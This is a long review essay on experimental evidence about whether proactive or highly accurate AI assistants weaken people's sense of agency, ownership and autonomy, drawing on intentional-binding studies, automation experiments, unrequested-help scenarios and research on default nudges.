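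Coyle, Moore and colleagues measured binding with a button and a beep in *I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions* (2012). Participants watched a small clock whose hand circled every 2.56 seconds, and pressed the button whenever they liked. A beep followed 250 milliseconds later. They reported where the hand had been when they pressed or, on other trials, when they heard the beep. For comparison, they also timed presses that caused no beep and beeps that came without a press.

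Suppose a woman presses the button when the clock reads 1,000 milliseconds and the beep follows at 1,250. If she made the average errors of the 18 participants, she would place a press that caused no beep at 996 and a beep she didn't cause at 1,266, which are 270 milliseconds apart. When her press causes the beep, she places them at 1,003 and 1,230, only 227 milliseconds apart. The 43-millisecond difference is the binding effect, and researchers interpret a larger effect as a stronger sense of agency. In tasks that leave no time to watch a clock, people estimate the gap instead, and researchers interpret shorter estimates the same way.

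Psychologists disagree about whether binding measures agency. Some think people perceive the time between any cause and its effect as shorter than it is, whoever was responsible. In a 2019 virtual-reality experiment, Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues found as much compression when people watched a virtual hand press a button as when they pressed it themselves. Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, suspected that the participants' estimates had drifted towards the average interval and hidden a real difference. To reduce this drift, they grouped trials with the same interval. Their 26 participants estimated the interval at an average of 271 milliseconds for their own presses, 335 for the virtual hand's and 308 when the button moved by itself. A second experiment, which mixed the intervals as Suzuki's had, also found more compression for people's own presses.

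That result supports the usual reading of binding, but others don't. *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, another virtual-reality study, found more compression for passive movements than for active ones at two of its three delays. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* argues that the effect of intention, where there is one, is rather small. Binding is therefore weak evidence by itself and more convincing when people's own ratings agree with it.

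### Help with reaching a chosen target

Coyle and colleagues' second experiment tested what happens when a computer helps people do something they already intend to do. On each trial, the 24 participants freely chose one of two identical targets, on the left and right of a screen, and moved a cursor to it from the centre. Software pulled the cursor towards the nearest target, and how strongly it pulled varied between blocks of trials. Hitting the target caused a beep after a short delay, and participants estimated how long the delay was.

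| Assistance | What the software did | Average error in the estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | −17 ms |
| Mild | Pulled the cursor gently while the person moved the mouse | −16 ms |
| Medium | Pulled it harder while the person moved the mouse | +10 ms |
| High | Took it to the target even if the person stopped moving | +5 ms |

A lower number means the delay felt shorter, which suggests more agency. Mild help made almost no difference. The sense of agency seems to have fallen between mild and medium help, and the strongest help didn't reduce it further. Coyle and colleagues had expected a gradual decline, and suggest that a computer may be able to help up to a certain point without the user feeling less in control.

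The evidence for a tipping point is weak. The drop was 26 milliseconds, far smaller than the differences between participants, and the overall difference between the four levels was borderline statistically significant. Nobody asked participants how much control they felt they had, so there are no ratings to compare with the time estimates.

If the drop is real, neither wrong guesses nor improving accuracy can explain it. There were only two targets, on opposite sides of the screen, so the software was extremely unlikely to mistake which one the person wanted at any level of help. The levels differed in how much of the movement the software did. The software didn't quite pre-empt the person either, because the person had already chosen a target when it stepped in. The experiment suggests that people can lose some sense of agency even when a machine correctly carries out their own choice.

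### Handing over an aircraft in stages

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, asked 13 people with no particular flying expertise to steer a simulated aircraft away from other traffic. Software detected the danger in every condition. In the least automated condition, the participant picked a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to carry it out. In the next condition, the software picked the heading. In the third, the software also set the heading, leaving the participant only the button to press, and in the last, the participant only watched.

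With each increase in automation, participants estimated a longer delay before they learned whether the manoeuvre had worked, and gave lower ratings of how far they had caused it. Because the two measures agreed closely, this is stronger evidence than the cursor experiment. However, automation did not significantly affect the time estimates at the shortest delay.

The third condition resembles an assistant that fills in a dinner order and waits for approval. Participants still had to press the button before anything happened, but they felt they had caused less than when they also set the heading. An approval button may therefore preserve only part of the sense of agency. But participants who did less also caused less, so their lower ratings may simply be accurate. Berberian and colleagues didn't ask whether participants minded. Avoiding a collision also involves little personal preference,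 and many people would happily leave it to a computer.

Later experiments found that a computer's help can make people feel more in control. Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, had 17 students steer a moving dot into a square using keys that responded after a delay. On half the trials, the computer secretly ignored key presses that would have turned the dot away from the square. At the two longer delays, the students finished faster and felt more in control when the computer ignored these presses.

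*Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021) examines when automated help stops increasing people's sense of control. Participants followed a moving target with a joystick while software reduced their errors by a fixed percentage. They felt more in control when the software removed a third of the error than when they had no help. Their ratings of control fell significantly below the unaided level only when it removed 95% or more, although they still thought their performance was excellent.

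People seem to infer that they are in control partly from things going well, provided they can plausibly take the credit. Both teams kept the help secret, which must have made it easier for participants to take credit, though Ueda and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt more in control even after hearing about the assistance. In the flight simulator, by contrast, participants could see which jobs the software had taken over. So help that corrects someone's own continuous movements may damage their sense of control much less than help that takes over a whole stage of the task.

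### Does a more reliable machine weaken agency?

Most of these experiments vary how much the machine does. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023) also varied how often the machine was right. The 34 people in the analysis watched a cloud of moving dots and pressed an arrow key to avoid it. They chose the arrow themselves on half the trials and had to press the one a computer chose on the other half. A sound followed each press, and participants estimated the delay.

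Participants perceived the delay between an action and its outcome as shorter than it was, by 159 milliseconds on average with the least reliable computer and by 127 with the most reliable one. If this compression, called binding, measures agency, people felt less agency as the computer became more reliable, which is consistent with the claim that accuracy undermines autonomy. The effect appeared only when the computer displayed its confidence in its answers.

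But the same people rated their satisfaction with the most reliable computer at 74 points, against 39 for the least reliable. They also showed slightly more binding when the computer forced a choice on them than when they chose freely, though the difference was just short of statistical significance. It would be strange if people felt more agency when they had less choice. Vantrepotte and colleagues had predicted the effect of reliability, reasoning that people put more effort into a task when their help is poor, and they think binding may reflect that effort. This is probably a better explanation than a dislike of accuracy, but it is hard to be sure because they deliberately left out direct questions about agency. The computer was also judging where dots were moving, which is quite different from predicting what a person wants.

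### Robots that know the goal

Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, studied a robot arm that combined its own commands with the user's. Twenty-four people used a joystick to guide the arm to a small can. The robot knew where the can was and always aimed straight for it. The arm moved in the direction given by

α × (robot's command) + (1 − α) × (user's command)

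where α ran from 0, full control by the user, to 1, full control of direction by the robot. As α rose, the arm took shorter paths, but people gave lower ratings to statements such as the one about causing the movement.

Suppose the can is straight ahead and the user pushes the joystick to the right as strongly as the robot's command. If α is 0.25, the arm moves about 18 degrees away from the direction of her push; if α is 0.75, it moves about 72 degrees away. If she pushes straight at the can, the arm goes where she pushes, whatever α is. Collier and colleagues found that people tended to feel less agency when the angle between their push and the arm's movement was larger. The robot always had the right goal, so people seem to have reacted to its taking a different route. An assistant that knows a woman wants curry might likewise annoy her by ordering through an app when she was about to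 ring the restaurant and chat to the owner.

Participants could later set α themselves with a dial. They kept it around a half in 54% of trials and near full automation in 20%, and they turned the help off in about 5%. But the dial started at a half, so these choices reflect the default as much as what people wanted. Collier and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm for three weeks. Full automation took them much less effort, yet on average they were more satisfied with manual control.

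For household robots, who is behind the machine may matter more than how independently it acts. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, described four robots to 21 people, mostly young women, and asked how much agency they would feel with each. From the answers, they estimated these average ratings out of 5:

| Robot | Estimated sense of agency |
|---|---|
| The user steers it by remote control | 3.4 |
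| It acts alone after the user has taught it by demonstration | 2.5 |
| It acts alone using the manufacturer's program | 1.5 |
| A hired professional steers it by remote control | 1.4 |

People expected to feel much more agency with the robot they had taught than with the manufacturer's robot, even though the one they had taught would work without supervision and follow their preferences. This suggests that a machine can learn what someone wants without taking away all sense of agency, at least when the person teaches it deliberately. An assistant that learns its user's habits from old emails may not preserve that sense as well. The descriptions also differed in that users could take over from the robot they had taught, while the manufacturer's robot might start jobs nobody had asked for.

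In Yang and colleagues' study, how much control participants wanted depended on the task. For watering plants and fetching the mail, they tended to prefer the two robots that acted alone. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies, most wanted to steer the robot themselves. However, they were only imagining life with a robot, and their preferences might change after a month of using one.

### Whose words are they?

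Writing tools are more like personal assistants, because a suggested sentence is partly a guess about what the writer wants to say. Researchers studying these tools usually measure psychological ownership, the feeling that the text is "mine". It overlaps with the sense of agency but also includes responsibility for the text and an emotional connection to it.

*Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) reviews several earlier experiments. In one, people felt little ownership of a postcard written entirely by an AI, yet they didn't credit the AI as the author. In another, people felt less ownership when the AI acted as the writer than when it acted as an editor, but they would accept lower pay in exchange for its help, so a weaker feeling of ownership doesn't always make people want to do the work themselves.

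People also felt more ownership when they worked the AI's suggestions into their text by hand than when the software inserted them. This fits the pre-emption claim fairly well, because the suggestions came from an AI either way and the difference was who inserted them. The extra work of inserting them by hand might also explain the result.

In *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026), people felt less ownership of documents they wrote with AI suggestions, even though they had asked for every suggestion and could accept or ignore it. The 176 participants each wrote three documents of at least 200 words: an email without help, a proposal with suggestions from an AI, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", an AI that the researchers presented as a writing coach. Each suggestion was at most one sentence long, and about 30% of the words in the assisted documents came from the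 AI. On a 7-point scale, ownership was 1.03 points lower for the proposal than for the email, and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter.

Some of that drop may be due to the tasks rather than AI. Nobody wrote a proposal or a cover letter without help, and people may care less about an invented proposal than about an email. A second comparison avoids this problem. The researchers randomly assigned half the participants to receive suggestions that matched the style of a sample of their own writing. They felt 0.43 points more ownership than the other participants, although they used about five percentage points more AI text.

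This counts against the accuracy claim, since a better match made the text feel more like the writer's own. But only the people who received matched suggestions had supplied a writing sample, and providing it may have increased their sense of ownership. Zhang and colleagues also matched the writers' style, not their opinions. Someone might welcome a sentence that sounds like her but be unsettled by one that states the argument she was about to make.

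### Moving the cursor and choosing the target

The feeling of having moved a cursor is different from the feeling of having chosen where it should go. Choice seems to affect the sense of agency. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review of research on people and machines, describes an experiment in which people felt the most agency when they had the most alternatives and the least when they had only one. But people can feel agency for reasons unrelated to choice. In *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency* (Nakashima and Kumada, 2022), participants pressed a key to stop a moving circle, knowing that on some trials it would stop regardless of what they did. On those trials, they felt more agency if the circle flashed when they pressed the key.

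To test the pre-emption claim, researchers could adapt the cursor experiment so that the software sometimes predicts the person's choice from earlier ones and starts moving before the person has picked a side. They would need to keep the amount of help constant and ask participants separately who chose the target and who moved the cursor. They could also test the accuracy claim by varying how often the software predicts correctly.

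Without such an experiment, a low sense of agency can't show that someone has lost any sense of autonomy. If the woman asks for her usual curry and the assistant handles the rest, she may hardly feel that she placed the order, but she knows she chose her dinner. If the assistant picks the dish and she presses "buy", she may feel that she placed the order but not that she chose the dish.

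## How do people respond when an AI assistant helps before being asked?

Unrequested help can be useful and still imply that the person needed it. An office worker whose AI assistant offers to finish her report may wonder whether she seems to be struggling. Psychologists call this self-threat, the feeling that an event casts doubt on one's competence or independence. Several recent experiments on proactive AI measure self-threat rather than how free people feel, so they provide only indirect evidence about the sense of autonomy.

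### Offers of help with a presentation

Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, asked 761 full-time American workers to imagine being consultants preparing a presentation for a client. Some read that they opened ChatGPT and asked for help with ideas for the next project meeting, and that it agreed. Others read that a message from ChatGPT popped up as they worked, beginning "Hey, let me help you with this." Two more groups read the same exchanges, but with a colleague called Taylor on Microsoft Teams instead of ChatGPT.

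The second experiment, with 571 workers, used a fictional PowerPoint add-on called PPointAI. One group asked it for help. Another received an unrequested offer of help that ended "Would you like me to proceed?" The third received a draft presentation with a message that began "Hey, I took the liberty of helping you with this."

In both experiments, participants then rated how much they agreed with five statements, such as that the helper made them anxious or made them question their competence.

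| Experiment and helper | How the help came | Self-threat (1 to 7) | Willingness to accept the help (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, colleague | Requested | 1.83 | 6.24 |
| 1, colleague | Unrequested offer | 2.83 | 5.46 |
| 1, ChatGPT | Requested | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| 1, ChatGPT | Unrequested offer | 2.70 | 4.91 |
| 2, PPointAI | Requested | 2.47 | 5.38 |
| 2, PPointAI | Unrequested offer | 2.93 | 4.88 |
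| 2, PPointAI | Already done | 2.84 | 5.08 |

In both experiments, participants found unrequested help from an AI more threatening than requested help, but the differences were small, between a quarter and just over a third of a standard deviation. With ChatGPT, whether the worker had asked for help explained less than 1% of the variation in self-threat. Every average threat rating was well below 4, the midpoint of the scale, so on average participants disagreed that the help threatened them.

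Asking for help reduced the threat much more when the helper was a colleague, Taylor, than when it was ChatGPT. Unrequested offers from the two were about equally threatening, so people who dislike such offers may be reacting to unrequested help in general and not to AI. ChatGPT was more threatening only when the worker had asked for help. Harari and Amir suggest this is because people can return a colleague's favour but not a program's, though they didn't test this explanation.

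The offer and the finished draft were about equally threatening, and the 0.09-point difference between them could easily be due to chance. Harari and Amir conclude that asking for confirmation may do little good once people have experienced the help as unsolicited. This result seems to count against the pre-emption claim, which implies that acting first does more harm than offering.

But the draft didn't take away the worker's choice, because she could delete it and nothing had gone to the client. It resembles an assistant filling in a dinner order without placing it. With the offer, the worker was also asked to upload the data, while the draft took no effort from her, and that convenience may have made up for some of the presumption. None of the five statements is about freedom or choice, and a worker could feel competent but still resent PPointAI for starting on her presentation.

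This evidence doesn't test the accuracy claim either, because the messages didn't indicate whether the ideas were good or whether the worker would have wanted them.

People who felt more threatened were less willing to accept the help, and Harari and Amir interpret this to mean that self-threat made them reluctant. But they asked about threat and willingness after the same short scenario, so someone who disliked the pop-up for another reason, such as the chirpy "Hey", might have rated it poorly on every question. They also acknowledge that the experiments measured what people said they would do, not whether they would stop using the assistant.

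### Does a more capable assistant threaten people more?

Diebel, Goutier and colleagues (2024), in *When AI-Based Agents Are Proactive*, asked 92 people to imagine that they were coding a new feature and taking longer than usual. In one version, participants asked an AI called CoCreator to take over. In the other, CoCreator interrupted to point this out and offered to take over. In both versions, participants had to type YES to hand over the job and would have no chance to review the code.

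People who read the version with unrequested help were less satisfied with the system (3.14 out of 7, against 4.23). They also agreed more strongly that CoCreator made them feel less able to do their work (4.21 against 3.45), which the researchers call a loss of competence-based self-esteem. The difference in self-esteem loss falls just short of statistical significance when the averages are compared directly, but it is significant after adjusting for factors such as age and how often people write code.

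Some of the loss probably comes from the remark about speed. A colleague who opened with "I have noticed that you are taking more time than usual" would annoy many people, even those desperate for help. In the version where participants asked for help, they said themselves that they were taking longer than usual.

The loss was larger among people who rated their own knowledge of AI highly. For someone with average knowledge, the loss was an estimated 0.8 points or so greater when the help was unrequested than when it was requested. The difference was nearly 1.8 points for someone one standard deviation above average and roughly zero for someone one standard deviation below. Diebel and colleagues measured how much participants thought they knew about AI, and CoCreator was equally capable in every version, so this result is not evidence for the accuracy claim. Harari and Amir make it look like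 such evidence by describing it as an effect of how much knowledge the AI showed. People who know the technology well may be more likely to take unrequested help seriously as a judgment of their speed, though that is only a guess.

*The Threatening Effect of Invoked Help from Highly Competent Intelligent Agents* (Adam, Diebel and Goutier, 2023) varied the AI's competence in a related experiment with 199 software developers. It found that unrequested help increased self-threat only when the AI was more competent than the developer. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to supporting the claim that anticipating wants too accurately undermines autonomy.

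But being good at a task is different from knowing what someone wants. An assistant might correctly guess which feature a developer wants next and then write it badly. The developers were comparing the AI's skill with their own, and the woman who orders curry on Fridays has no such comparison to make. Competence and anticipation overlap mainly when someone takes pride in predicting what people want. For example, a man who thinks he is good at choosing presents for his wife might well feel outdone by an assistant that chooses better ones.

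In a scenario experiment with 135 people, *Proactive and Reactive Help from Intelligent Agents in Identity-Relevant Tasks*, Goutier, Diebel and colleagues (2024) found that unrequested help increased self-threat more when the task mattered to the person's identity. High stakes may have a similar effect. In four studies of almost 4,000 consumers, Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2024) attribute people's reluctance to use AI for high-stakes decisions to self-threat. A novelist may therefore resent an unrequested paragraph far more than an unrequested calendar entry, even if the assistant predicted both equally well.

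*The New Social Image* (Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian, 2026) varied the AI's competence and initiative separately. Fifty participants watched videos of a team leader working in a meeting with an AI that was more or less competent and more or less proactive. Some imagined how they would see themselves, and others how they would see a co-worker. Participants generally felt that the work was more their own, and more meaningful, when the AI was less competent or less proactive. An AI's initiative can therefore reduce people's sense of ownership and meaning, even apart from its skill. But "competence" here again means skill at the job, and feeling that one's work is one's own isn't the same as feeling that one chooses freely.

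### Refusing help without feeling less free

A few studies examine autonomy more directly. Ahmad Husairi (2024), in *Delegation of Purchasing Tasks to AI*, reports three experiments in which handing purchases to an AI restricted people's sense of choosing and deciding for themselves, and made them less likely to adopt the AI. This fits the pre-emption claim, and shopping is much closer to a Friday dinner than a client presentation is.

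In *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS*, Mihale-Wilson (2025) studied technological paternalism, in which technology steers or overrules people for their own supposed good, by asking 305 people about 23 everyday scenarios. They broadly accepted soft paternalism, which usually means steering people while leaving them free to refuse. They consistently resisted fully autonomous actions by the technology, but didn't always see those actions as reducing their own autonomy.

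A person's refusal of proactive help is weak evidence that the help would have made her feel less free. She might not want an assistant to book her dentist's appointment because it could pick a bad time or a clinic that charges too much. She might also object to how much it would have to know about her, since proactive help often relies on personal data, a tension that Atabaki Nia and Mirhoseini (2026) call the privacy–proactivity paradox. She could have either objection without feeling that the appointment was hers to choose. But people may also resist because they sense a loss of autonomy that they don't recognise as one.

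In a companion study, *From Whether to How Much* (2025), Mihale-Wilson asked 272 people how much of each of 23 mundane tasks they would delegate. The most common choice was partial delegation. Many people seem to want an assistant to do some of the work but not all of it, a preference that a yes-or-no question would miss.

A questionnaire's wording can also hide the effect that the accuracy claim predicts. In *Exploring Peoples' Perception of Autonomy and Reactance in Everyday AI Interactions*, Sankaran, Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed 328 people videos of someone using eight applications, including a film recommender, a thermostat and a navigation system. Participants used five statements to rate how much autonomy each application left its user. One was "The system provided choices based on the user's true interests." A more accurate recommender would score better on that statement almost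 by definition, even if its user felt less free, which biases the scale against the accuracy claim.

Sankaran and colleagues also drew some participants' attention to the AI with an icon and a line of text, which made no difference to perceived autonomy. But the cue barely worked, since participants who saw it rated the presence of AI at 3.90 out of 5, against 3.76 for those who didn't. Nearly everyone seems to have assumed that AI was involved. All the participants were also judging somebody else's experience, and an observer may think a shopper has plenty of freedom when the shopper herself feels hurried.

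### A robot that checks its guess

*Design and Evaluation of Service Robot's Proactivity in Decision-Making Support Process* (Peng, Kwon and colleagues, 2019) had 36 participants each shop for shoes three times with a real robot assistant rather than an imagined one. A hidden experimenter worked out what they meant and triggered the robot's replies. The highly proactive robot made strong assumptions about what the shopper wanted and acted on them. The moderately proactive one made some assumptions but let the shopper verify them. The least proactive one made no assumptions and had to be told what the shopper wanted.

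Participants found the moderately proactive robot the most helpful and were most eager to have it serve them again. They rated the highly proactive robot the least appropriate, although it could give them a lot of information. They had more control with the least proactive robot, but they had to start an exchange about six times per session, compared with two or three times with the others.

The moderate robot's advantage more likely came from how it behaved than from the shoes it suggested. Positive comments made up 50% to 55% of participants' reactions to the recommended shoes with each robot. But participants tried to talk over the highly proactive robot an average of 2.5 times per session, compared with 0.7 times for the least proactive one.

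This result fits the pre-emption claim better than Harari and Amir's does, because the robot that checked its guesses did better than the one that acted on them. However, Peng and colleagues asked about helpfulness and appropriateness, and a robot that keeps talking can be rude without affecting anyone's autonomy. Participants were also buying for a fictional customer, so the robot wasn't guessing what they themselves wanted. People shopping for their own shoes might mind more if a robot had already chosen a pair, or be more impressed if it chose the right one.

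### What people do with real suggestions

The most detailed evidence from daily work comes from programmers. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) added unrequested suggestions about code quality to a commercial code editor and recorded how developers responded over five days of ordinary work. A small notice announced each suggestion, which developers could open, dismiss or ignore. They opened just under half of the 229 suggestions, but the share depended heavily on when the suggestions appeared.

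| When the suggestion appeared | Number | Opened | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the developer saved a finished piece of code to the project | 155 | 52% | Not reported separately |
| After the developer gave the AI an unclear instruction | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| After the developer rejected an edit by the AI | 39 | 31% | 62% |

A rejected edit may be evidence that the developer didn't want the AI's help just then, although the researchers had thought it might instead signal an unmet need. One participant compared these suggestions to advertising. If so, the assistant mispredicted what the developer wanted, and a more accurate one would not have made the suggestion. Developers who had just finished a piece of code were in the mood to review it, so they welcomed the same kind of help more.

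People may open a suggestion without accepting it. Only 27% of the 15 people who completed the final survey rated the suggestions as reliable, and 47% felt comfortable accepting them. The number of active users fell from 18 to 8 over the five days. Some may have tired of the notices, and others may have been busy. Eight of the 18 chose to keep using the feature after the study, though all of them had volunteered and already used AI regularly.

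People also find it easy to ignore help. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026), writers set up AI partners that then offered suggestions as they wrote. The writers ignored 641 of 1,100 suggestions (58%) by continuing to type. They described this as a natural, low-effort way to dismiss a suggestion, especially when they already knew what to write next.

People who carry on without objecting don't necessarily agree. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined nearly 1,800 real conversations with chatbots and found 395 points at which the assistant proposed how it would proceed. Users often moved on without explicitly agreeing. If a user eats a curry that the assistant ordered without being asked, the assistant can conclude that she was hungry, but not that she wants it to order next week's dinner as well.

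Studies of imagined help and studies of real help each have weaknesses as evidence. In a scenario study, researchers can assign participants at random and change almost nothing except who starts the exchange, so they can be fairly confident about what caused a difference. But participants read an abrupt message from an assistant they have no history with, then answer several questions about whether it made them feel inadequate. A developer who gets an unrequested offer at work can glance at it and carry on. Scenarios may therefore exaggerate the effect of a single unrequested offer, and they may also understate how irritating repeated offers become.

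The studies of real use have few participants, most of whom were already willing to try the technology, and their data are more often clicks than reports of how free people felt. Participants could also ignore the suggestions without consequence. The studies show that many people put up with unrequested suggestions and some want more of them, but they can't show how people would feel about an assistant that regularly spends their money.

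Findings from real use may also explain why people found an offer no less threatening than a finished draft. *ProAgent* (2025) describes an assistant that uses sensor data to work out when someone needs help. Its 20 test users disliked messages that only asked whether they wanted help, which many saw as needless interruptions. They preferred concrete information such as arrival times and price comparisons. Several were glad of suggestions about where or what to eat because they often struggled to decide. An offer without content interrupts people and implies that they need help, but gives them nothing useful. "The usual curry is $15 tonight, shall I order it?" tells the woman the price and leaves the decision to her.

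### Would people mind if a friend did it?

Most people would call a husband thoughtful if he handed his wife a cup of tea as she came through the door, before she asked for it. If he also remembered that she takes lemon on Sundays, she would probably like it more. If an assistant could make people feel understood in the same way, they should welcome its help more when its predictions are more accurate.

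In Harari and Amir's experiment, an unrequested offer of help from Taylor, a human colleague, was as threatening as one from ChatGPT, so having a human helper doesn't by itself remove the threat. But a colleague might be a rival for promotion, and other people would judge the worker by the task. When a man makes his partner tea, her career isn't at stake. His guess that she wants it is also evidence of affection because it takes attention and effort, and she can do the same for him tomorrow, whereas an assistant's guess takes no effort and gives her no favour to return.

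Some evidence suggests that people welcome suggestions from an assistant that seems to understand them. Two-thirds of the developers in Kuo and colleagues' survey could easily see how the suggestions related to what they were doing, and one said most were exactly what they wanted. Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which data analysts preferred suggestions that fitted their own analysis and expertise. In a brainstorming experiment they describe from the same year, people found it easier to come up with ideas alongside an AI that shared their way of thinking. But working with an AI also made those people feel that the ideas were less their own, so feeling understood may not prevent that loss of ownership.

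An assistant's manner may matter as much as how well it understands the user. In a 2021 study that Ghosh and colleagues describe, Steve Whittaker and his co-authors compared three robot characters: a highly proactive "buddy", a moderately proactive "butler" and a less proactive "sidekick". People preferred the more proactive characters because they seemed more energetic and upbeat. This conflicts with the shoe-shopping experiment, where the moderately proactive robot did best. One possible reason is that people were judging a personality in Whittaker's study and getting a job done in the shoe-shopping one, and they may enjoy a lively companion without wanting it to make choices for them.

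A good friend knows what a woman likes to eat and also whether she minds someone else ordering for her, perhaps because they have agreed that whoever arrives first orders for both. An AI assistant that correctly predicts her curry order every week may still not have learned whether she minds it ordering for her.

Friends also notice when they get it wrong. A husband who brings his wife tea can see from her face whether she didn't want it or just didn't want it yet. An assistant often has only an ignored message to go on. Programmers who tested an early version of Kuo and colleagues' tool often rejected suggestions because they had moved on to another task, not because they disapproved. An assistant that took every rejection as a mistake about their preferences would misinterpret many of them.

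## Can people lose autonomy without noticing?

Researchers usually study autonomy by asking people how free they feel or by watching whether they push back. Both methods can miss a loss of autonomy that people don't notice. Someone whose choices an assistant has quietly shaped may feel as free as before and have no reason to resist, even though she has less actual autonomy.

The closest evidence comes from research on nudges, which are changes in how options appear that steer people without removing any option or changing its price much. The best-known nudge is the default, which resembles an order that an assistant fills in and the user can change.

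### Defaults that move choices but not feelings

Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder (2021), in *The effect of nudges on autonomy in hypothetical and real life settings*, asked people taking a short paid survey to stay five more minutes for a longer version, without extra pay. In one experiment with 454 people, 45% agreed when both answer boxes were empty, and 61% agreed when the researchers had already ticked the box for the longer version. The two groups felt equally autonomous, judging by their agreement with statements such as "I feel that my choice is definitely an expression of myself." In a larger repeat, ticking the box in advance raised agreement only from 43% to about 49%, which could be chance, and again made no difference to how autonomous people felt.

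People who only imagined this choice were more pessimistic about their autonomy. Those who read an explanation of how the ticked box would influence them expected to feel less autonomous than those who imagined empty boxes (3.69 out of 5, against 3.90). *And How Would That Make You Feel?* (Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder, 2020), from the same team a year earlier, found a larger gap. People who imagined renting a flat with 14 environmentally friendly extras already selected expected their autonomy to be 3.36 out of 5, compared with 3.89 if nothing was selected. The expected score was also 3.89 if the form openly urged them to think of the environment and select as many extras as possible.

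People seem to dislike the idea of a default more than the idea of open persuasion, yet they don't report feeling less free when they encounter a default. They may overestimate how much a default would bother them, as people do with many future events. Or it might bother them if they noticed its influence, but they don't.

If people merely fail to notice a default's influence, telling them about it should change how they feel. In *Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?* (2018), Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues gave 498 students €10 each and asked how much they would donate to a fund that buys up carbon permits. Students gave €1.82 on average when they had to type in an amount, and €2.95 when they saw a button with a default donation of €8. Those who saw the same button with a warning that the default might influence them gave €3.04, and found it no more threatening or irritating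 than students who saw no warning did.

Disclosing a nudge usually leaves both people's choices and their sense of autonomy unchanged, according to *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024), a review of experiments on disclosing nudges. In one exception, disclosure cut the share of people who donated part of a 50-cent bonus from 62% to 50%. In *Nudging* (2023), an experiment with 623 people, more people followed a default once they knew about it. But Michaelsen notes that in several experiments, only about half the participants or fewer could correctly answer a simple question about what the disclosure said, so many of those who received a warning were still unaware of the nudge.

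A loss of autonomy that only a few people feel may also barely change the average. In one of Michaelsen's experiments, almost 1,200 Americans decided whether to keep a 20-cent bonus or give it to hurricane relief. About 36% gave it away when the form had no default, and 44% did when giving was the default. Felt autonomy averaged 7.92 out of 9 in both groups. But the default probably changed the decisions of only about nine people in a hundred. If each of those nine had felt a full point less free, the average would have dropped by just 0.09, too little for the experiment to detect reliably.

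In these three comparisons, all with real decisions, the default clearly changed people's choices in two and didn't lower average felt autonomy in any. The Americans who faced the default did see it as slightly more of a threat to their freedom (2.95 out of 9, against 2.55), so some of them apparently noticed its influence and didn't mind much. *How Do People Evaluate Default Nudges?* (Michaelsen and Sunstein, 2023) likewise concludes that people who encounter defaults generally don't think their autonomy has suffered.

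People who follow a default and still feel autonomous may be right. Someone with no firm view on hurricane relief may take a default donation as advice, agree with it and donate for a reason she endorses. The experiments show that defaults can change what people do while barely affecting how autonomous they feel, but they don't establish that anyone who followed a default acted against her own values.

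People can feel freer even when a default influences their choices more. In *Beyond Standard Defaults* (Ge and Jiang, 2026), shoppers in China chose between an ordinary detergent and a greener one that cost about a fifth more. With no default, 47% chose the greener one, compared with 71% when it was the default and 91% when the default came with a short explanation. In a second experiment, people who could read the explanation felt less compelled than those who saw the plain default (2.72 versus 3.73 out of 7).

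According to the explanation, the green detergent helps protect the environment, and the regular one was also fine for anyone who didn't see that as a priority. Some shoppers may have found this a good reason, and if so they lost no autonomy. Others may have been reluctant to admit, even to themselves, that the environment wasn't a priority. The lower scores for feeling compelled could have come from either group. The purchases were also imaginary, and Ge and Jiang couldn't check who had opened the explanation. For a computer mouse, which people don't think of as a typical green product, giving reasons made no significant difference.

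### Wants a person has and wants she wishes she had

None of these defaults depended on knowing anything about the individual. A default based on a person's past choices seems less worrying because it offers what she tends to want, though those choices may be a poor guide to what she wants for herself.

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished wanting something from wanting to have that want. One of his examples is an addict who wishes his craving didn't move him to take the drug. Frankfurt concluded that such a person lacks free will in an important sense, even though nobody is stopping him from doing what he wants.

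Suppose that on 20 of the 46 Fridays when the woman ordered curry, she wished she were the sort of person who cooked. An assistant that always predicts curry is right about her orders 92% of the time, but its prediction matches what she wishes she did on only 26 of the 50 Fridays, or 52%. If the company measures accuracy by her orders, it will never see the difference. She may not feel any loss either, because she wanted each curry when she ate it.

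This is a fault in what the assistant predicts, and a better prediction might correct it. She could tell the assistant that she wants to cook more, or it could infer this from an email about a cookery course. But someone still has to decide whether to follow the craving or the resolution on a particular Friday. If the assistant decides, it overrules her for her own good, which people in Mihale-Wilson's survey consistently resisted. Philosophers also dispute whether the resolution should take priority. If she got it from an advert that made her ashamed of her eating habits, it may be no more her own than the craving.

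An assistant also can't learn from her past choices about tastes she hasn't acquired yet. She ordered something other than curry on four of the 50 Fridays, and on nights like those she might find a dish she prefers. An assistant that always acts on its best guess would order curry on all 50, because curry is the most likely choice every time. It would be right 92% of the time, but she would never try anything new. If it then counted every order she didn't cancel as a success, its records would wrongly indicate that she only ever wants curry.

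If one new dish in eight becomes a favourite, trying four new dishes a year would give her a new favourite every two years. With the assistant, she wouldn't discover these favourites, and she couldn't miss them because she would never have tasted them.

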